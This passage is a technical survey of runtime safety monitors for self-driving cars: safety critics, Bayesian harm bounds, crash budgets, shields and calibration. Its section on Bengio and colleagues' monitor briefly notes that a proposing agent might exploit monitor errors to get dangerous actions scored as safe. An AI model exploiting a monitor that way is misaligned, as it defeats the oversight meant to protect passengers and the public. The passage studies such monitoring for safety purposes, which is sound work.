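Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state s is already a failure and 0 otherwise. E is the average over what might happen next, with the two policies continuing to drive together. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 1 and every run ends at its first failure, Q is the probability of ever failing. With a smaller γ, later failures count for less. For example, with ten decisions a second and γ at 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen in three seconds gets a score of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74.

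Setting γ to 1 would make the score a true probability but could make it less useful. In simple navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when γ was too high, the critic gave raised scores to so much of the map that they hardly distinguished safe places from unsafe ones.

They trained the critic by adjusting the network to reduce the squared difference between its score for each recorded step and the right-hand side of the equation. The right-hand side contains Q(s′, a′), the network's own estimate for the next step. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from every step before the run ends, but errors in the estimate for one step also carry over into the estimates for earlier steps.

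Suppose braking late behind a lorry leads to a state with a true crash probability of 0.20. The training data contain few such states, and the critic estimates it at 0.02. This error then spreads to the critic's score for late braking, which also ends up at about 0.02. More recordings of late braking will not correct that score until the critic also has enough data on what happens afterwards.

The recovery policy can make matters worse because it seeks actions with low risk scores, and so tends to find those whose risk the critic underestimates. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained two critics and used the higher score. This helps when the critics make different mistakes, but both can be wrong where their shared training data has a gap.

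A safety critic needs examples of failure. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected these by deliberately steering towards obstacles. In one object-handling task, they gave the critic 20,000 recorded steps but found that 1,000 were enough for good performance. They tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to failures was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the robot.

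In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure occurred, so the critic had predicted the failure but the recovery policy could not prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the same alarm could be used to call a human supervisor. In a car, the supervisor would have to respond within seconds.

#### Safety critics in driving

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used safety critics at simulated junctions without traffic lights. They too trained two critics and used the higher score, with a limit of 0.05. When an action exceeds the limit, their system changes the steering and acceleration in up to 50 small steps that lower the score. If the score is still above the limit after the last step, the car carries out the action anyway.

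In 500 test runs per manoeuvre, the car with safety critics crashed or left the road in 2.8% of left turns, 1.6% of straight crossings and 0.4% of right turns. Without the critics, the same design had rates of 4.8%, 4.6% and 3.6%.

These critics predict a cost, not a probability, so the limit of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance of a crash. The cost rises when the predicted outlines of two vehicles, enlarged by 20% to 50%, overlap, and it rises more at higher speed. The predictions assume that other vehicles keep their present speed and rate of turn, so if a driver is about to accelerate into the junction, the cost does not reflect this until the acceleration begins.

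Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, tested Recovery RL itself on a similar simulated junction. An ordinary learned policy ended 21.1% of its runs in a collision or another serious violation. Recovery RL reduced this to 15.0%, but the car got stuck in 42.0% of runs, up from 3.5% with the ordinary policy. In denser traffic, Recovery RL cut violations from 35.3% to 15.8% of runs, and the car got stuck in 47.3%. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the rigid threshold. Their own method relaxes or tightens a safety constraint according to how uncertain the policy is. In the lighter traffic, 4.5% of its runs ended in a violation and the car got stuck in 3.2%.

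This comparison may be unfair to Recovery RL. Li and colleagues gave it the same limit of 0.2 as several other methods, but their cost includes closeness to other vehicles and to the edge of the road, so just driving close to another car could push the score over the limit. The original Recovery RL counted only actual failures, and its designers tuned the limit for each task.

Choosing a threshold is a problem for other critics too. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) describes a planner that revises its proposed motion when a learned critic predicts a collision. On driving data from Waymo, a threshold of 0.8 caught only 31% of potential collisions, and the first warning came 1.9 planning steps, or about one second, before the collision. With a threshold of 0.7, the first warning came 7.4 steps before. A threshold of 0.75, with up to five corrections per step, gave the best balance between avoiding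 collisions and making progress.

A critic can also estimate whether the car can still recover. The system in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) estimates both the future safety of the original policy and how easily the car could return to a state that policy can handle. It uses these estimates to determine when to modify the policy's actions. In one hazardous scene from recorded traffic, the original policy braked but still hit a vehicle at its side. With the modification, the danger passed and the original policy resumed control at 9.9 seconds. This result comes from a single scene, in which the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the car did.

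A critic's score depends on its training data and on the policy that produced them. Even a perfectly trained critic predicts only how often failure follows if that policy keeps driving in traffic like that in the data. After a software update changes the policy, the old scores may no longer apply. In unfamiliar traffic the critic still outputs a score, which may be low simply because the data contain no crashes of the kind that could happen there.

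### Allowing for several theories of the world

The methods described so far rely on a single model or a single body of experience. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how a monitor could bound the risk when several theories fit the data and nobody knows which is true. Their proposal is for AI systems in general, and they did not test it on driving, but the reasoning applies to any monitor that can reject an action.

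In this framework, each theory assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Each theory also has a prior, its probability before the data are observed, and a posterior, its probability afterward. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability the theory assigned to the data.

Suppose a car is evaluating a lane change, and two theories about the driver behind fit its sensor data. Under the first, which has posterior probability 0.9, the driver is attentive and the chance of a crash is 0.001. Under the second, which has posterior probability 0.1, the driver is looking at a phone and the chance is 0.2. The average, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.021. If the driver is looking at a phone, this average is nearly ten times too low.

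A pessimistic monitor instead picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. The products here are 0.0009 and 0.02, so it picks the phone theory and uses its crash probability of 0.2. Bengio and colleagues proved that, after enough data,

P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃)

where x is the situation and proposed action, τ* is the true theory, and τ̃ is the theory with the largest product. The result has several conditions. The candidate theories must form a finite or countable set that includes the true theory, and the true theory must have a prior above zero. No two theories may be identical, and the observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution.

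The proof relies on the true theory having the highest posterior once there is enough such data. The pessimistic theory's product of posterior and harm probability is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its posterior is no higher, its harm probability must be at least as high. But the result gives no figure for how much data is enough.

Driving data are not independent draws, because what a car observes depends on what it did before. For such data the researchers proved another bound. The monitor ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The proposition is:

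If α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest value given by any theory the monitor keeps.

P(τ*) is the prior of the true theory, and δ is the tolerated chance that the bound fails. The bound holds for all times and all proposed actions at once. It holds because the posterior of the true theory has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior, so a small enough α keeps the true theory in the set. The true theory must still be among the candidates, but the data no longer have to be independent.

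Such a bound can be true but useless. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ at 0.05, α has to be below 0.00005. The monitor must then keep theories with a posterior of about one in 20,000, and if even one of them predicts a certain crash, the bound is 1. Every probability is at most 1, so this bound gives no information, and a monitor that acted on it would reject every action.

Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound, which divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ × P(τ*). With the same numbers, the divisor is 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of 0.5 and a harm probability of 0.001 gives a bound of 10. In practice, designers don't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior either and have to assume a minimum.

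#### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested these bounds on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The average rewards of the ten options depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 equally likely theories. If a reward exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended in a "death". Otherwise an episode lasted up to 25 choices. The monitor blocked any option whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a rejection threshold, and the episode ended if it blocked all ten.

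They plotted average deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes for different rejection thresholds:

- A monitor that knew the true theory allowed almost no deaths at low thresholds, but many at 0.1. A 10% risk on each of 25 choices would give a 93% chance of dying.
- A monitor that averaged over the theories allowed no deaths at low thresholds and frequent deaths at higher ones. It generally earned less reward than the monitor that knew the truth.
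- The pessimistic monitor with α close to 0 allowed few deaths even at higher thresholds, but it rejected almost every option and earned little.
- With α close to 1, the pessimistic monitor kept very few theories, rarely rejected anything, and allowed frequent deaths.

With intermediate values of α, the pessimistic monitor did about as well as averaging, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. The proven bound does not justify those settings, because it applied only where α was small enough to make the monitor extremely cautious. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the bound guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. When α was large, the monitor usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50% chance of exploding.

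The experiment's list of theories also always included the true one. This is probably impossible for driving, because a list of theories about human drivers is likely to leave out some real behaviour. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong when the true theory is missing, using an example similar to a fair coin. If the only candidate theories are that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, the posterior never settles and keeps swinging between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

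One problem they leave open is how to compute the posteriors and find the pessimistic theory fast enough to use while a system is running. Neural networks could approximate both, but the approximations would have errors. The agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit those errors by finding dangerous actions that the monitor scores as safe.

Later work in the same programme has moved towards averaging. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the expected probability of harm across all plausible interpretations of the data and its instructions. This avoids relying on a single theory, and one far-fetched theory can no longer block every action. But the true probability of harm can be higher than the average, as the lane-change example shows.

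*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this proposal further. Its monitor compares the predicted odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it holds back. If the natural logarithm of the ratio exceeds a limit, the system withholds its output, which can trigger a safe fallback policy. This comparison would make sense in driving because braking has risks too. If changing lanes has a crash probability of 0.01 and braking has one of 0.001, the odds differ by a factor of about ten, and the logarithm is about 2.3.

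A proof shows that, under assumptions about how the predictor is trained, training is unlikely to produce one that underestimates harm in the coordinated way needed to get dangerous outputs past the monitor. The proof does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also uses the posterior probability of harm given the data, not the true probability. If a hazard is real but the data give no reason to expect it, the monitor can allow the dangerous action while the guarantee still holds.

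## Sharing a crash budget among the decisions of a drive

The monitors described so far apply a limit to one action or one manoeuvre at a time, such as the one chance in 10,000 that Bouton and colleagues allowed at each step of a left turn. Whether such a limit is strict enough depends on how many decisions a car makes and how many crashes people will tolerate. Designers can treat a tolerable number of crashes or deaths per hour as a budget and divide it among the decisions of a drive. But even a monitor whose probabilities are exactly right can approve each action separately and still let the total risk of the drive exceed the budget.

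### Tolerable rates

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that no car can guarantee zero accidents, because a car hemmed in by traffic can't stop other drivers from hitting it. To set a tolerable rate, they start from human driving. Using public US accident statistics, they put the probability of a fatal accident at 10⁻⁶ per hour of human driving. At their assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, that is one fatal accident per 30 million miles.

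"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving, a thousand times lower than the human rate of 10⁻⁶, on the assumption that society will demand far more of machines than of people. It justifies the figure only briefly, citing the fatality rate of air bags and aviation standards, where 10⁻⁹ is the probability that a wing will spontaneously detach in mid-air. The target is a guess about what the public will accept. A fleet with a rate of 10⁻⁷ would miss it by a factor of 100, yet would prevent nine in ten of the deaths that human drivers would have caused.

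The only official figure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and requires each manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria. A footnote offers an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can demonstrate that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The binding test is therefore a comparison with human driving, and 10⁻⁷ is one way to apply it. The European criterion does not amount to "ten times safer than a human", because the American and European figures cover different countries and mixes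 of vehicles.

The same regulation has absolute requirements for particular situations. For example, at speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 and left the indicative criterion unchanged. It added requirements for cars that park themselves, which may drive at no more than 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid hitting anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path. European law thus sets a tolerable rate for driving in general and bans collisions in listed situations.

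UN News (2026) reported in June that the United Nations rules will require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and to monitor how the vehicles perform after deployment. The rules depend more on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a structured safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft of a parallel global technical regulation sets no single performance figure either, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

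The UN regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

### From a rate per hour to a risk per decision

A policy that decides four times a second, like the one Hoel and colleagues tested at intersections, makes 14,400 decisions an hour. Dividing the hourly rates by that number gives each decision an equal share of the budget:

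| Rate per hour | Where it comes from | Average time between events, driving non-stop | Equal share per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Estimate for human drivers in the US | 114 years | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁷ | Indicative EU criterion | 1,140 years | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻⁹ | Target proposed in 2017 | 114,000 years | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

These shares are far smaller than the thresholds that researchers use. Suppose a monitor approves a plan for the next ten seconds if the chance of a safety violation is at most 0.001. If every plan has the maximum risk, the car will average one violation every 10,000 seconds, or about every 2.8 hours. Even a limit of one in a million per decision, at four decisions a second, allows an average of one crash every 250,000 seconds, or about every 69 hours. At that rate, a fleet of a thousand cars on the road at once would have a crash about every four minutes.

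The rates in the table are for deaths, and most crashes kill nobody, so a crash budget can be larger. But even if only one crash in a thousand were fatal, a crash every 69 hours would still cause more than 140 times as many deaths per hour as the EU criterion allows.

The arithmetic depends on how small risks combine. The most general rule is the union bound:

P(at least one crash) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

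Here pᵢ is the probability that decision i causes a crash. The bound holds whether or not the decisions are independent. If they are independent and all have the same probability p, the probability of at least one crash is exactly 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as it was for separate trips.

If each decision in an hour of driving has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, the union bound gives a crash probability of at most 1.44% for the hour, and the exact formula gives 1.43%. The two results differ noticeably only when the total probability is large. After a million such decisions, the bound is 100% and the exact formula gives 63%.

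Errors in driving decisions are often correlated. A car that misreads a lane marking may make fifty bad decisions in a row, but they will probably cause one crash, not fifty. In the extreme case where all decisions fail together or not at all, the probability of a crash over the whole drive is p, the same as for a single decision. The union bound can therefore greatly overestimate the probability of a crash, though it never underestimates it.

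Another bound suits monitors better, because a monitor scores each action in the situation the car has actually reached. If the chance of a crash is at most q at every decision, whatever happened before, the car survives each decision with probability at least 1 − q. The chance of a crash over n decisions is then at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, even if the outcomes of the decisions are not independent.

#### A cap is not an average

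All of these are upper limits. A threshold caps the risk of each decision it lets through, but the crash rate depends on the average risk. Suppose a monitor uses a threshold of one in a million. In a quiet suburb, 1% of a car's decisions have a risk of five in ten million and the rest have practically none. The monitor approves them all, and the car crashes once every 13,900 hours on average. In a busy city centre, where 20% of decisions have that risk, the monitor still approves them all, but the car crashes once every 690 hours.

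The policy itself can also raise the average. A policy that picks the most rewarding permitted action may often pick one with a crash probability just under the threshold, since slightly riskier driving tends to be faster.

And the cap applies only to actions that pass. When the monitor rejects an action, the fallback policy acts, and its risk may be above the threshold. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that includes this risk. In their setting, a learner drives while an expert policy stands by, and the expert takes over if it would have been unlikely to choose the learner's action itself. They assume that the expert's own action is unsafe with probability at most ε at each step. The expected number of failures, with later ones counting for less, is then at most

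ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

Here γ is the discount factor, η is the lowest probability the expert can give an action for it to pass, and K measures how many actions pass. The factor 1/(1 − γ) acts as a number of steps, and is 100 if γ is 0.99. If ε is one in a million, the first part of the bound is then one in 10,000. Raising η makes the check stricter and lowers the bound. But η is at most 1, so the part in brackets never falls below 2, and a stricter threshold cannot make up for a fallback policy that is itself too risky.

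It makes more sense to let some decisions use more of the budget than others, and to keep track of the total, than to hold every decision to an equal share. Using the equal share as the threshold is the simplest rule, and for the EU criterion it would mean overruling the learned policy whenever a decision's risk was above seven in a trillion. This would waste most of the budget, because nearly every decision on an empty road carries far less risk than that. A left turn across traffic might carry thousands of times as much, and the policy would never be allowed to make it.

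### How a drive can exceed the limit when every action passes

Heck and colleagues study this problem in Markov decision processes with known probabilities and a limit ν on risk over the whole run. A method called the δ-shield permits some avoidable risk at each step, unlike a classical shield, which permits none.

A δ-shield uses two numbers. V(s) is the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve from state s. Q(s, a) is the crash probability if the car takes action a now and then drives as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if

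δ × Q(s, a) ≤ V(s)

With δ at 0.5, the shield allows an action if its risk is at most twice the lowest achievable. Otherwise, the shield replaces it with one of the safest actions.

The trouble appears in an example with only three steps, given here in driving terms and with risks far higher than on a real road. Suppose a car meets two slow tractors and then a narrow bridge. Overtaking either tractor causes a crash with probability 0.1, and waiting behind it is safe. The bridge has a crash probability of 0.1 whatever the car does. The limit on the crash probability for the whole drive is 0.2.

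At the first tractor, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, from the bridge alone. Overtaking and then driving as safely as possible has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. Half of that is 0.095, which is below 0.1, so the δ-shield permits it. At the second tractor the numbers are exactly the same, and the shield permits overtaking again. A car that overtakes both tractors has a total risk of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.271

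This exceeds the limit, although every probability was correct and each action passed the check. Comparing Q directly with the limit would not help, since 0.19 is below 0.2 both times. Bouton and colleagues used a check with the same form and the same weakness.

At the second tractor, the δ-shield calculates the risk afresh from the present state and keeps no record of what the car did at the first. If the car overtook the first tractor, that risk no longer counts, because the car survived it. But the limit applies from the start of the drive, so it includes the runs that ended at the first tractor. Whether the car may overtake the second tractor therefore depends on what it did at the first. Overtaking is acceptable if the car waited, which makes the total 0.19, but not if it overtook, which makes the total 0.271.

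A risk that a car has already survived does not change the risk its passengers face from then on. It still matters to whoever is responsible for the fleet, because out of a thousand cars that follow this policy, about 271 will crash.

Tuning δ does not solve the problem. In this example, any δ above about 0.53 blocks both overtaking manoeuvres, although one of them would be fine. If some policy could avoid crashing altogether, V is zero and the shield blocks every action that carries any risk. An additive version permits a fixed increase in risk instead of a multiple. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, it often had no effect on the policy or behaved like the classical shield.

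### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield with a memory could handle the tractors. But the same research includes a proof that memory is not always enough. It concerns two properties that a designer would want:

- Strong safety means that the crash probability of the shielded drive stays within the limit, whatever policy the shield is paired with.
- Strong permissiveness means that if a policy already keeps within the limit by itself, the shield never interferes with it.

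When the limit is zero, the classical shield has both properties. Heck and colleagues proved that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can have both.

To follow the proof, imagine that a diversion sends the car to junction A or junction B with equal probability. At either junction the car can wait, which is safe, or pull out, which in this artificial example always causes a crash. The limit is 0.5. Consider three policies:

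1. The first pulls out at A and waits at B. Its crash probability is 0.5, which is within the limit.
2. The second waits at A and pulls out at B. Its crash probability is also 0.5.
3. The third pulls out at both, so it always crashes.

Suppose the car arrives at A and the policy proposes pulling out. The shield's inputs are the route so far and the proposed action, and both are the same under the first and third policies. Those policies differ only in what they would do at B, and the car is at A. Blocking the action would interfere with the first policy, which is within the limit, so a strongly permissive shield must let the car pull out at A. The same argument applied to the second policy shows that the shield must also let the car pull out at B. It therefore never stops the third policy, which crashes every time, so it is not safe.

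Better sensors or more accurate probabilities would not change this result, because the example already assumes both are perfect. The shield lacks information about what the policy would have done in other situations. If engineers could list a policy's choices in every situation, they could calculate its total risk before the drive and would hardly need a shield, but no such list exists for a learned policy.

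### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Given the theorem, designers must choose which property to weaken. Heck and colleagues propose two shields, one for each choice, and both track the risk accumulated so far.

The optimistic shield adds up the extra risk that the policy has taken so far compared with the safest possible driving:

incurred risk = Σ P(reaching step k) × [Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ)]

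The shield permits an action as long as the total stays within ν − V(s₀), where s₀ is the start. This works for the tractors, where the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Overtaking the first tractor uses 0.09. The car then reaches the second tractor with probability 0.9, so overtaking that one too would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. The shield blocks this because the total would be 0.171. If the car waited at the first tractor, overtaking the second uses only 0.09 and is permitted.

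The optimistic shield fails at the two junctions. The budget is 0.5, and the car reaches each junction with probability 0.5. Pulling out at A therefore uses exactly the whole budget, and so does pulling out at B. When the shield checks the choice at A, it leaves out the risk of pulling out at B, because it calculates the risk as if the policy would make the safest choice everywhere else. It therefore allows the third policy at both junctions, even though that policy always crashes. The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, but it guarantees only that some policy within the limit could have made the choices seen in any one drive.

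The pessimistic shield instead calculates as if the policy would make the most dangerous choice everywhere else. It starts from the highest crash probability that any policy could have and requires the car to reduce it to the limit by making safer choices. With the tractors, the worst policy has a crash probability of 0.271, so the car must reduce it by 0.071. Overtaking the first tractor doesn't reduce it at all, so the shield blocks that choice. Waiting there reduces it by 0.081, so the car may then overtake the second tractor.

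This shield is strongly safe, but it blocks many actions. At the junctions, it never lets the car pull out, so the car uses none of its budget of 0.5. On a real road, the worst imaginable policy would almost certainly crash, so the car would have to drive with the greatest caution for most of the trip. The shield would allow riskier actions only near the end, when they would be of little use. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the classical one.

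A saturated shield is strongly safe and as permissive as it can be without breaking the limit. At the junctions, one saturated shield lets the car pull out only at A, and another lets it pull out only at B. Others split the budget, so that the car may pull out with probability up to p at A and up to 1 − p at B. The highest crash probability under each of these shields is exactly 0.5. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one of them, so someone has to decide how to divide the risk between the junctions.

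#### Building a nearly saturated shield

Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that finds one in a finite time. They approach it step by step from a log of earlier drives:

1. Start with the classical shield, which permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry in the log, which consists of a history and an action the policy proposed after it.
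3. Add the action to the permitted ones for that history, and calculate the crash probability of the worst policy that the shield would now permit.
4. Keep the addition if that probability is within the limit, and otherwise discard it. Then return to step 2.

The result is safe at every stage, but it depends on the order of the log. If the log begins with the car pulling out at A, the shield will permit that and permanently refuse pulling out at B. An early entry of little use can take up budget that a valuable later entry needs.

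The shield can also add permitted actions while the car is in use. It blocks a new risky action the first time, checks it after the drive, and permits it on later drives if the total crash probability stays within the budget. Granting permission during the same drive would be unsafe because each check would start from the same shield and add only one action. A car that reached A could get permission to pull out there, and so could a car that reached B instead. A policy that always pulls out would then crash every time, as before.

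#### What the shields cost

The researchers tested the shields on four small models: a slippery corridor, two drone deliveries and a battery-powered device. None involved road traffic. These are their results for a drone policy trained without regard to safety, on the smaller delivery task and with a limit of 20%:

| Shield | Failure probability | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
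| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Additive δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built during use | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The δ-shield broke the limit because it never intervened. It did much worse in the power-management task, with a failure probability of 47.9% against a limit of 1%. It did better in a few cases, such as with a drone that chose its actions at random. There it kept the failure probability at 5.2%, well within the 20% limit, and permitted more actions than the shield built from a log.

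The shield built from a log permitted three times as many actions as the classical shield, but it used the entire crash budget to do so, reducing the failure probability only from 24% to the 20% that the designers had declared acceptable. With a limit of 1%, it permitted 21.8% of this policy's actions, hardly more than the classical shield. For a drone policy trained to be cautious, the log-based shield permitted 83.0% of actions at the 1% limit, compared with 55.4% for the classical shield. The number of extra actions that a small budget allows therefore depends heavily on the policy. The limits for road deaths are many thousands of times stricter than any in these tests.

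The shield that grows during use would be fast enough for a car. On one processor core, it handled 700 to 1,800 queries a second, and a driving policy needs perhaps 20. The classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900. The growing shield used up to 432 megabytes of additional memory, compared with at most 10.5 for the classical shield. In most tasks, the shield built from a log came close to its full permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps.

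The model is the harder requirement, because the method assumes that the designers know every state and every probability. The largest test model had about 87,000 states, far fewer than the grid that Bouton and colleagues needed for one junction. The log is also a problem, because each entry permits an action only after one particular history, and two drives through a city almost never have identical histories. A shield without memory avoids this by permitting an action whenever the state recurs, but this made it much less permissive in several tests, including the one in the table.

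### Thresholds that change during the drive

A simpler method does without a model of the whole drive and recalculates the threshold at each step from whatever remains of the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its version the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, or CPSS. If B is the budget for a drive of T steps and Cₜ is the cost so far, the threshold at step t is

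τₜ = g × (B − Cₜ)/(T − t)

The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. If the cost of the proposed action exceeds τₜ, the fallback policy acts instead.

Suppose the budget is 1 for a drive of 100 steps. In light traffic, with g at 1, the first threshold is 0.01. If the first 50 steps use 0.004 each, the car has used 0.2 and 0.8 is left for the other 50, so the threshold rises to 0.016. In dense traffic, with g at 0.5, the threshold at that point would be 0.008. If every action stays within its threshold, no step uses more than its share of what remains, so the total cannot exceed the budget.

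The paper describes the shield as becoming stricter as the budget runs down. The formula has that effect only if some step uses more of the budget than its threshold allowed. If every step stays within its threshold, the budget part of the formula stays level or rises, and any tightening comes from g.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks (merging, motorway driving, crossing an intersection, and a racetrack), each with four levels of change in the traffic. The average collision rate fell from 0.0822 for the learned policy alone to 0.0069 with CPSS. The reduction was largest on the racetrack, from 0.0863 to 0.0032, and smallest at the intersection, from 0.0450 to 0.0073. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of an adaptive threshold from that of having a shield at all. Separating them would require a comparison with a well-chosen fixed threshold.

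With CPSS, collisions at the intersection became rarer under a moderate level of change in the traffic, even though the average minimum distance to other vehicles or unsafe boundaries fell from 6.38 to 4.11. The paper takes this as a sign that the shield lets the policy drive close to others when the action is still acceptable.

The budget in CPSS limits a cost that measures how close the car comes to other vehicles, not crashes themselves. CPSS uses this cost because collisions are too rare in short simulations to provide a useful signal. A proof that the total cost stays within B therefore does not bound the crash probability.

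The proof also assumes that a feasible fallback exists, meaning an action whose cost is within the current threshold. This assumption is most likely to fail in dense traffic, where the shield matters most, because the factor g lowers the threshold while nearby cars raise the cost of every action, including braking. In the experiments, the fallback was the available action with the lowest predicted cost, and nothing ensured that this cost was within the threshold.

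## Checking that the risk score matches the real risk

Dividing up a crash budget works only if the probabilities counted against it are roughly correct. Engineers test a monitor on held-out data, which are recorded or simulated drives not used to train it. They use these data to choose a threshold and to check whether a score of 0.01 corresponds to one failure in a hundred cases. A monitor can separate dangerous moments from safe ones fairly well and still give probabilities wrong by a factor of a hundred.

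### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the held-out data contain 100 moments shortly before a failure and 10,000 other moments. Counting the alarms at three possible thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 of 100 | 2,000 of 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 of 100 | 500 of 10,000 |
| 0.20 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 10,000 |

Raising the threshold from the lowest value to the highest cuts false alarms by a factor of 40 but increases missed failures tenfold. The severity of this trade-off depends on how much the scores of dangerous and safe situations overlap, and only a better monitor can reduce that overlap. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, point out that if dangerous and safe situations had the same distribution of scores, no threshold could tell them apart. If the distributions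 did not overlap at all, one threshold would catch every failure with no false alarms.

The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common failures are. In the example, about one moment in 100 preceded a failure. If only one in 10,000 does on the road, and the monitor's error rates stay the same, a threshold of 0.05 produces about 500 false alarms and 0.8 correct ones in every 10,000 moments, so only about one alarm in 600 is correct.

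Designers pick the threshold that does best on the held-out data, so its performance there is partly luck. Testing the threshold fairly means fixing it and then counting alarms on drives that weren't used to choose it.

### Good ranking and correct probabilities

To check calibration, engineers group held-out moments by the failure probability the monitor gave them. They then plot how often a failure followed in each group against the predicted probability. If the monitor is calibrated, this calibration curve lies along the diagonal. For example, a failure follows about 100 of every 10,000 moments with a score near 0.01.

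Ranking moments correctly by risk is a weaker property than calibration. Suppose a monitor outputs the square of the correct probability, which turns 0.1 into 0.01 and 0.01 into 0.0001. The moments stay in the right order, so a threshold set to produce a given number of alarms still flags the same ones. But anyone who compared these scores with a limit on crash risk would understate a real risk of 0.01 by a factor of 100. Calibration isn't enough by itself either, because a monitor that gives every moment the average failure rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to brake.

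Checking small probabilities takes a lot of data. If a stated failure probability of 0.01 is correct, engineers should expect 100 failures in 10,000 moments, give or take about ten by chance. To check a stated probability of one in a million with the same relative precision, they would need 100 million moments.

### SRP, a probe of three driving policies

The probe that Liang and colleagues built, SRP, shows how far a good ranking can be from a usable alarm. They took three end-to-end policies, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, and left their weights unchanged. While driving, each policy computes lists of numbers that represent the other road users, the car's own plan and the layout of the road. SRP multiplies each list by learned weights, with separate weights for each of these three kinds, and so gets a danger value ℓ for every item. It combines the N values as follows:

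g = log[(1/N) × Σ exp(ℓᵢ)]

If one car has a danger value of 5 and nine other items have 0, g is about 2.8, whereas the plain average is 0.5. One dangerous car can thus trigger the alarm in a busy scene. Dividing by N keeps the score from rising just because there are more items. A final step converts g into a score between 0 and 1. The probe has at most 2,300 learned numbers and adds at most 2.7% to the policy's running time.

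The policies drove 220 simulated routes from Bench2Drive, with 132 used to train the probe, 44 for validation and 44 for testing. The training label for each moment was 1 if a failure followed within two seconds. Such moments are rare, so Liang and colleagues weighted them by the ratio of other moments to these. This weighting alone means that the score is not a probability. If one moment in 20 precedes a failure, the weight is 19, and training pushes the score for a moment with a true risk of 5% towards 0.5. The researchers also warn that the scores are not calibrated across policies, so a score of 0.6 may not mean the same risk for UniAD as for VAD.

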